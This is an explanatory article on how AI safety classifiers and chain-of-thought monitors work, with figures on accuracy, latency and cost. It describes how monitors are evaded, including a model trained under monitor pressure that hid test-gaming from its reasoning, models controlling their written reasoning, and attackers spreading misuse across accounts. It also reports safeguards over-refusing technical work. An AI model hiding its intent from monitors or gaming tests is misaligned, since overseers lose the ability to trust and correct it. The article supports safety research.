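This flexibility comes with limited accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. Such a test is hard if every label has to be right at once, because a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies gets all five right only 47% of the time. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks, so a policy-reading model suits a new or changing rule, while a company with a stable rule and many labels is probably better off training a classifier.

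Usage rules change, so labels made before a revision may no longer match them. A new version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, took effect on 12 November, and the company promises further updates as technology and risks evolve. An operator who compares a classifier's accuracy before and after a revision should first relabel the test set.

### Holding a response or showing it

If a classifier needs the whole response, the text must either be held until the check finishes or be shown to the user unchecked. In the loan example, holding the 400-token response made the user wait eight seconds for the first word, not counting the classifier's running time. For a 4,000-token response, the wait would be at least 80 seconds. If the text is streamed, a harmful sentence at token 120 of the shorter response is on the screen for at least 5.6 seconds before the classifier can flag it.

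Removing a response after the classifier flags it helps if the reader is the person at risk, such as a teenager who has just received a cruel reply. It does little against someone who asked for the harmful text, because their software can save each word as it arrives. Holding the response until the classifier has checked it is therefore most useful where a single answer could do serious damage.

A product could also classify the prompt first and hold only the responses to suspicious prompts. Most users would then see no delay, but this approach could miss cases like the tiger example, where the question was harmless and only the reply was harmful. "Safety classifiers that act while the response is being written" covers the other way to avoid the delay.

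Anthropic's classifiers evaluate responses "before or after delivery", according to *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the classifiers are Claude models with special prompts or extra training, and that several can run at once, each checking for a different type of harm. Each additional model that reads the conversation requires more computation. According to Maginative, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total computation to safety reasoning in some launches.

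### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper way Anthropic has found to check conversations after delivery, which is to have Claude assess its own responses. After each response, the software adds a short instruction along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

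The method takes little extra compute because it reuses the KV cache. As a language model processes text, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses when producing later tokens. The software stores them in the cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. When Claude finishes a response, the cache already covers the conversation, so the model only has to process the short instruction and generate a few tokens to make the assessment.

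A separate classifier has to process the conversation from the beginning, usually along with a long policy. In a conversation of ten 2,000-token turns, a classifier without its own cache that rereads everything after every turn processes 110,000 tokens to check 20,000. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment added less than 2% to computation on real traffic, while some separate classifiers use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

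Claude can work without the full policy in its prompt because it learned the rules in training. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. The training loss covered only the assessments, which kept Claude from also learning to reproduce the harmful requests. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded assessments that had the correct format, verdict, category, subcategory and statement about refusal, and a priority close to the stronger model's. A major policy change would therefore probably require new training, whereas an operator of gpt-oss-safeguard could just edit the policy text.

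Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier's labels, so a harmful conversation that Fable 5 caught and the classifier missed would count as a false alarm.

More capable models were much better at the task. 凤凰网 gives detection rates of about 16% for the smallest of four models and 96% for the largest, also at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In another experiment, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Detection of the missing type hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. The model had evidently learned enough about fraud from its general training, which covered much of the internet, to recognise it without labelled examples.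 This is encouraging for detecting new kinds of misuse, though fraud was not new to the model.

### Late for one response, early for a campaign

Self-assessment would make a poor real-time block. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, immediately blocking flagged conversations reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. A blocked attacker learns which wording was flagged and can try another. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background, so attackers get no such feedback. Each night the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team.

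Grouping conversations by customer also makes flags much more reliable. Suppose an honest customer has 20 conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more false flags is about 0.1%. A customer with five harmful conversations among 20, each with a 78% chance of detection, will get at least three flags about 93% of the time. Requiring three flags per customer, instead of acting on a single flagged conversation, therefore raises the detection rate from 78% per conversation to about 93% per customer and cuts the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

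In practice the errors aren't independent, because a company that tests its clients' security may discuss attacks constantly. Anthropic can add authorised targets to the assessment instruction, so that Claude doesn't flag work on those targets but still flags attacks on others.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. 凤凰网 describes some of the cases. One API customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the assessments uncovered a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before stealing their money. The assessments also identified attempts to extract Claude's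 reasoning to train other models, and agents that acted without the user's permission.

In these cases, the alarm for each harmful response came after delivery. An alarm on the first night of a scam that would have run for 30 days could still prevent 29 days of harm, but this is detection rather than early warning because the scam has already begun. The amount of harm prevented depends on how much a customer can do between reviews, and the child-abuse case shows that this can be a very large amount.

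Criminals can also spread a campaign over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once to copy Claude's abilities, and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated requests. If each account had only one suspicious conversation per day, none would reach three flags. An investigator would have to link the accounts first, for example by payment details or similar prompts.

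A provider can search for misuse long after the event only if it has stored the conversations. Anthropic did such a search when it discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The classifier flagged about nine chats per million, far fewer than one with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag. However, reading only the flagged transcripts can't show what the classifier missed.

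Some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep their data at all. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes storing their conversations in a cloud the customer controls. It mentions thefts of customers' login credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The system entered public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, and is meant to find misuse "spread across many requests".

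### A model as its own judge

A model used to judge responses may share the faults of the model that wrote them. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that persuades Claude to help an attacker is still in the conversation Claude later assesses. A small separate classifier understands less, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. O’Shei expects companies to use self-assessment alongside fixed controls that no model can get around by persuasion.

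The objection is strongest for attackers who can adapt, and the 54% success rate against real-time blocking suggests that they often get past both Claude's refusals and its assessment. It is weaker for attackers who receive no feedback. Claude may also recognise a request as harmful even after answering it, because classifying is a different task from answering and Claude was trained for it separately.

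Zhang and colleagues call the assessment preliminary and use it as an additional layer of defence, so separate classifiers and human reviewers can still catch what Claude misses. This helps less when the layers make the same errors. According to 凤凰网, Claude inherits the blind spots of the model that taught it, and a future model that had learned to deceive its users could also lie in its assessment. Self-assessment is therefore much better evidence of what users are doing than of whether Claude can be trusted.

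## Safety classifiers that act while the response is being written

If a classifier can only score finished responses, the operator must either delay the text or show it unchecked. A streaming classifier scores the response repeatedly while the model writes it, so the software can stop the response partway through. However, the classifier has to score unfinished text, and a single false alarm is enough to cut off an acceptable answer.

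### Why fragments are harder to judge

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary safety classifier again after every new token. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference*, using classifiers they had trained on complete responses. When a 7-billion-parameter classifier read each finished response once, it caught 92% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones. When it checked after every token, it caught 98% but wrongly flagged 37%, even after the researchers reduced false alarms by choosing the best number of flags, from one to ten, to require before stopping a response.

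Part of the problem is that the classifier treats a fragment as a complete answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. *FreoStream* (2026) likewise identifies the missing future tokens as streaming classifiers' main handicap. Checking after every token also gives the classifier hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm.

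The number of checks may matter more than the missing text. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, also trained classifiers on complete responses, but scored each fragment separately instead of stopping at the first flag. Given only the first 30% of each response, the classifiers kept about 85% to 95% of the PR-AUC they achieved on complete responses.

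Rereading the text at every check also wastes computation, as does rereading a whole conversation after each turn. A streaming classifier stores its earlier calculations, so it processes each token only once.

### Learning where a response becomes unsafe

Training a classifier on fragments requires a label for each fragment. Giving every fragment the label of the finished response would mark a first word such as "The" as unsafe whenever the response later became harmful. Boundary detection avoids this by training the classifier to recognise the point where the text becomes unsafe.

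For this purpose, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses. A language model labelled each sentence in the harmful responses. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and left words such as "of" as harmless. This method is crude because an innocent noun in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. The researchers had tried two more direct ways of finding the harmful words, but neither gave reasonable labels.

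A streaming content monitor trained on the dataset scores each token and stops the response once k tokens have scored at or above a threshold. Increasing k raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. A service for children might therefore use a small k, and a customer-service chatbot a larger one.

During training, a second scorer judged the whole response, which taught the monitor something about how fragments tend to continue. If h is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest score of any token, the training rewarded a high value of:

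1 − h + h × m

With h = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the value is 0.28, and raising m to 0.9 increases it to 0.91. The monitor therefore learned to give at least one token a high score whenever the response as a whole looked harmful. Li and colleagues removed the second scorer after training.

The 7-billion-parameter monitor caught 97% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. It did far better than the ordinary classifier that checked after every token, and on average it needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens.

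Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 21 sentences, so 18% of a response is nearly four sentences. Almost half the sentences in these responses are harmful, and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly, so the first four sentences would typically include one or two harmful ones. The monitor probably spared readers most of the harmful text, but its typical alarm seems to have come after that text began. It did respond to some earlier cues, such as the word "However" in a response that first called poaching illegal, just before the text turned to instructions.

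Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream defines the boundary more carefully. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several language models wrote continuations from each point in an unsafe response. The boundary was the first token that met two conditions. At least 85% of the responses completed from that point had to be unsafe or controversial, and a large language model had to judge that the text so far was already unsafe, without guessing what would follow. The second condition prevents a harmless opening from counting as unsafe just because the models tend to continue it with unsafe content.

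Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only after flagging two consecutive tokens. The example monitor in the opening section wrongly flags 1% of tokens, which causes a false alarm on about 98% of sound 400-token responses. Requiring two flags in a row would reduce this to about 4% if errors on neighbouring tokens were independent. The real benefit is smaller because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, but the rule delays an alarm by only one token.

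Requiring longer runs of high-scoring tokens would reduce false alarms further but could miss short harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues therefore stop a response after one token with a score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens with scores of at least 0.70. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks one sentence at a time, because its developers consider decisions about single tokens unstable. It shows each sentence only after checking it. For a 25-token sentence generated at 50 tokens a second, the reader would wait half a second plus the time for the check.

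The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores about two points lower on F1, on average, than the version that reads finished responses. Its developers also tested when it flags unsafe content, using 813 unsafe responses. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each, because they often disagreed about the exact token. In nearly 86% of cases, the first flagged token was in that sentence. Reasoning text was harder, and on 569 samples that included a model's reasoning, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

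### Forecasting where a response will go

A boundary detector learns to wait until the text is unsafe, so it is not designed to give early warning. StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, introduced in April, instead predicts how harmful the finished response is likely to be. In simplified notation, the value it learns to predict is:

V(x, y) = E[J(x, y + c)]

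Here x is the prompt, y is the text so far and c is a possible continuation. J is the harm score, from 0 to 1, that a safety classifier gives the completed response, and E is the average over likely continuations. Since nobody can list every continuation, the researchers estimated the average from M samples:

V(x, y) ≈ (1/M) × Σ J(x, y + c(i))

Suppose a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, an example from *Llama Guard*. The table shows invented scores for four sampled continuations at two points in the answer.

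| Text so far | Harm scores of four completed responses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "The cheapest way to get a tiger is" | 0.1, 0.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.30 |
| "The cheapest way to get a tiger is from a zoo, after closing time" | 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a good forecaster would raise an alarm at the second point, before the response has told the user to steal anything. Qwen3Guard's labelling would probably still treat the text up to that point as safe. All four continuations are harmful, but a judge who read only the existing text might not find it unsafe.

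The sampling happens only before training. Kavumba and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of four Llama and Qwen models and scored them with Qwen3Guard. Once trained, the classifier estimates V directly from the prompt and the text so far. The classifiers they timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. At 50 tokens a second, a new token appears every 20 milliseconds, so the software can usually act before the next one.

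### What counts as "on time"

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 unsafe responses. They counted an alarm as on time if it came at any point up to the end of the first unsafe sentence. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter versions, with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode:

| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
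| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard was on time for about 22 more responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream because it missed fewer responses. Of the responses that each classifier flagged at all, StreamGuard was on time for 97.4% and Qwen3Guard-Stream for 97.6%, so the result doesn't show that forecasting led to earlier alarms.

The deadline is also lenient, since an alarm near the end of the sentence counts as on time even if a reader of streamed text has already seen most of the harmful statement. Kavumba and colleagues chose this deadline because an unsafe sentence often starts with neutral words and the annotations don't show exactly where the harm begins. Because an alarm can come after the harm begins, "on time" here doesn't mean early warning as the opening section defined it.

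The first sentence is unsafe in 91% of the responses, so most of the test measures whether a classifier flags a response that is harmful almost from the start. A useless rule that flagged every response at its second token would nearly always be on time. Only about 73 responses start with a safe sentence, too few to affect the overall score much.

All 813 responses are unsafe, so the test can't measure false alarms. Kavumba and colleagues measured those separately on safe responses that share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so StreamGuard's lower miss rate wasn't simply due to flagging all responses more readily.

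The timing of the alarms depended on the training targets. When trained on the highest harm score among the continuations instead of the average, the classifier flagged 95.1% of the unsafe responses on time, but its false-alarm rate rose to 6.8%. With the lowest score, it flagged 82.5% on time and had a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. The results also depended on which model wrote the continuations. With Llama 3 8B alone, the classifier flagged 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2.5 7B alone. The harm forecasts partly reflect how those models behave, so they may be too high for a model that is better at turning a bad start into a refusal.

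### Reading the response or only the prompt

If harm usually begins in the first sentence, a classifier could do well just by recognising harmful prompts. Mishra and colleagues measured how well the prompt alone predicts harm, using 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts. Only 3.7% of the responses were harmful, so random scoring would give a PR-AUC of about 0.04. The researchers trained five classifiers on prompts with complete responses, then tested them with and without the response.

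| Classifier | PR-AUC, prompt only | PR-AUC, prompt and full response |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

For the first four classifiers, the prompt alone gave 55% to 72% of the PR-AUC they reached with the full response, so a good score on the first few tokens may depend heavily on the prompt. Llama Guard 3 was an exception. It was almost useless when given only the prompt, but it was the best of the five when given the full response, and its PR-AUC was already about 0.78 after 30% of the response.

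For four of the five classifiers, most of the improvement over using the prompt alone came within the first 10% of the response. An opening such as "I can't help with that" or "Sure! Here is how" often shows whether the model is going to comply. But early detection is harder when a response doesn't reveal its direction immediately. Mishra and colleagues didn't run a complete monitor that stops responses, so their study doesn't measure how much harmful text would appear before an alarm.

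Judging the prompt can raise an alarm before the first token, but it also blocks many safe answers. In this study, 53% of prompts had a malicious label, but only 8.5% led any of the seven models to give a harmful response. Prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs. Part of the disagreement arose because some sources labelled prompts malicious for trying to override the model's instructions, rather than for asking for harmful content.

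Lenin and colleagues tested whether a streaming classifier based its labels on the response or only on the prompt. They gave it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A classifier that used only the prompt would give both responses the same label, so it would mislabel one in every pair. Their first version labeled both responses correctly in 13.9% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

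The likely cause was the training data. Of its 144,721 unsafe responses, 98% were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well in training without waiting for a response to turn harmful. The researchers then generated 106,043 more responses, pairing each safe response with an unsafe one to the same prompt. About half of the unsafe ones began safely. They trained a copy of the classifier on these responses and averaged its weights with those of the original. The average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had used the first version's mistakes on the same benchmarks to design the new data.

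In an earlier attempt, the safe and unsafe responses in each pair came from different models. Accuracy on the pairs jumped to 88%, but the average F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the classifier had partly learned a different shortcut, which was to recognise each model's writing style. In the final version, the same model wrote both responses in a pair.

### Constitutional Classifiers

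Anthropic built its streaming classifiers mainly to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier checked each prompt, and another checked the response as the main model wrote it.

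At every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. It is trained to predict the finished response's label from each position. If 30 of 100 training responses with the same opening turn out to be harmful, the best score for that opening is 0.3. The score is therefore a kind of forecast, like StreamGuard's, but the classifier learns it from one actual ending per response instead of several sampled ones.

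The researchers gradually changed the training to use the highest score so far instead of the latest one. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the highest score so far is 0.1, then 0.7, and stays at 0.7. This matches how the classifier works in practice, because a low score at the third token can't restart a response that the software stopped at the second.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the output classifier stopped responses before the user had received something dangerous. They used about 10,000 attempts to get chemical-weapons information past the model's safeguards, and the two classifiers together blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier stopped a response, the researchers cut the text at the token that triggered it. A language model then compared the remaining text with the answer of a model without safeguards, and judged 117 of the shortened responses harmful, or 1.17%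 of all attempts.

This is a better test of timing than the position of the alarm because it depends on whether the text that got through was dangerous. But the 1.17% overstates how well the output classifier performs on its own, because the denominator includes attempts that the prompt classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. If the output classifier had stopped 2,000 responses, for example, 117 would be almost 6% of them. The figure also excludes the 3.3% of attempts that neither classifier blocked, though some of those may not have produced a harmful answer.

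An alarm also has to take effect promptly. In an earlier trial, a software error let outside testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

The earlier prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

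### Lower cost and fewer refusals

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks. The old output classifier couldn't see the prompt, so it missed some responses that were recognisable as harmful only alongside it. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reads the prompt and response together. A streaming classifier therefore needs the prompt to assess the response, although HaloGuard's first version shows the danger of relying on the prompt too much.

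The exchange classifier used more compute, so the next version added a lighter classifier that screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The latest version replaced the lighter classifier with an activation probe. The table compares the four systems. A serious bypass is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Share of real traffic refused | Serious bypasses found |
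|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in cost is much clearer than the improvement in security across the last three systems, because their bypass counts (one, two and five) are too small to compare reliably. If the old system added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 study, the latest would add less than 1%.

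In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second-stage classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Even if every refusal were a mistake, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.05%, which is below the roughly 0.09% that the monitor in the opening section's example needed for half its alarms to be correct.

The probe's errors also overlapped less with the external classifier's errors than two external classifiers' errors did with each other, so combining a probe with an external classifier caught attacks that text-based classifiers alone missed. However, the probe reads the model's activations, so a customer of a closed model can't build the same system.

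Outside operators can still use small text-based classifiers. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters and uses 0.37 milliseconds of computing time per token on one Nvidia H100 chip when it checks 64 responses at once. But each round of 64 checks takes 23.7 milliseconds, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second would have to slow down to about 42 for every token to be checked before the next one appears.

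### Safeguards on current models

The very low refusal rates in the 2026 study don't apply to Anthropic's most capable public models, which need protection against more kinds of misuse. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that Claude Fable 5, without its safeguards, would be as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the general public. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

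When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 may answer in place of Fable 5, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. The remaining share, under 5%, isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges above, because one session can contain many exchanges.

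The rate can be much higher for technical work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that in independent tests affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's accuracy on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, compared with a pass rate of 17.6% on those that went to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. A biologist or security researcher may therefore see far more false alarms than the average user.

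Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. The company reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

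## Reading the model's written reasoning

A streaming classifier can't flag a problem until the response begins. Reasoning models first write out their working, called a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens. If a plan for the response appears there, a monitor can raise an alarm before the response starts.

Suppose the model in the loan example had reasoned for 600 tokens before answering, and had written at token 50 that simple interest would be good enough. A monitor that recognised the mistake at that point would have 550 tokens, or 11 seconds at 50 tokens a second, before the response began. If the failure is a false or harmful statement in the response, any alarm during the reasoning is an early warning. The alarm may still come after the model has committed to its answer, because models often keep reasoning past that point.

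The monitor is usually a second language model. It receives the user's request, the first model's reasoning and a question, such as whether that model is trying to cheat on a test, and returns a verdict or a score. It may also receive the first model's actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for agents that does this and can stop a conversation.

### Why a plan might appear in the text

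*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for this kind of monitoring. The paper, whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons why the text might reveal a plan.

The first reason to read a model's written reasoning is that the model can't do some long reasoning without writing. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an earlier one unless the model writes a token, which then goes through all the layers again, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. People may still not be able to understand that text, although models trained on human writing tend to use words in the ordinary way. The text may also leave out the incriminating part of the reasoning.

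The second is propensity, meaning that models often write down thoughts even when the task doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such remarks may appear because training usually rewards only the final answer, which puts little pressure on models to leave them out.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is fragile because changes in training or design can make the reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises signs of bad intent in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by leaving out the signs while still misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues also warn that heavier training on final answers could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, and that new designs could let models reason in internal numerical states instead of text. *Does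 Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) says it is unclear how much less effective monitoring would be for such models.

Even with current models, written reasoning that shows no sign of bad intent is weak evidence of safety when the task doesn't require written reasoning, since any bad intent could stay in the model's activations and never appear in the text.

### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

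Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually drives the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which it can fail to do so:

- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words don't describe that computation.
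- The wording carries hidden information that an ordinary reader can't see.

To test whether the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, they alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. To test whether the reasoning carries information beyond its plain meaning, they paraphrase it and see whether the model does worse.

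Written reasoning doesn't have to be perfectly faithful to be useful to a monitor. Suppose the user in the loan example adds that a friend expects the total to be €13,000, and the model writes a simple-interest calculation that arrives at €13,000 without mentioning the friend. If the friend's expectation drove the answer, the reasoning is unfaithful. A monitor that checks the choice of formula would still catch the error, but one that looks for undue influence from the user would probably miss that influence. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also notes that reasoning can be useful evidence without faithfully explaining the answer.

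Monitors seem to have the most trouble detecting influences that act mainly on the final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which monitors did worse when a planted hint mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it.

### How well it works on current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the question is whether a change such as an added hint influenced the first model's answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the first model took to solve a problem, or a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

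The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives it as a simple product:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of problem cases with a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. Astra tended to write less reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote almost none. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning was also less useful to the monitor than Sol's, but this gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

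The gap didn't close in two of the tests. One used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification, much as in the example of the friend's €13,000.

Astra can also control its written reasoning better. OpenAI gave models harmless instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lower-case letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The test measures ability, not intention, but a monitor is less trustworthy if the model can shape the text the monitor reads.

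The necessity argument has held up so far, as OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires. But fewer tasks now require written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks Astra can complete without it may have grown about tenfold. On those tasks, a monitor may have only the model's actions to examine.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause the decline by grading Astra's reasoning directly, so avoiding that mistake isn't enough to keep reasoning monitorable. It hasn't identified why Astra has greater control. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning remains legible and informative.

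### How training removes the signs, and how it can restore some

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured two kinds of damage to a model's written reasoning. The first came from training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which developers do to save money. A second model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The loss was modest, but it occurred without any training directed against a monitor.

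Training against a monitor did far more harm. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to write programs that passed the tests it could see but often failed hidden ones. Because its training also included a monitor, it had learned to keep the cheating out of its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating programs.

To repair the damage, Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model for reasoning that is informative about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each with an output. In simplified notation, the reward for reasoning z with output o is:

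reward = (1/length of o) × [log P(o, given z) − log(average of P(o, given each sampled reasoning))]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the bracket is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the bracket would be zero, because the reasoning would give no information about it. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. The full method also limits how much the outputs after a given piece of reasoning can change, which makes the model less likely to develop a private code.

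| Qwen model | Cheating programs caught | Other programs flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training under monitor pressure | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Repaired, without the limit | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| Repaired, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version without the limit has a better g-mean², but it would probably be worse for an operator. If one program in 100 were a cheat, about 9% of alarms would be correct with the limit and 3% without it. Rewarding reasoning length alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so most of the gain came from what the reasoning contained. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating programs in the repaired model with the limit.

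### Predicting whether a model will comply

Much of this evidence comes from finished reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether monitors could predict from a model's finished or unfinished reasoning that it would comply with a harmful request. The study used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had been trained for safety, but later training on long worked solutions had made it more willing to give harmful answers.

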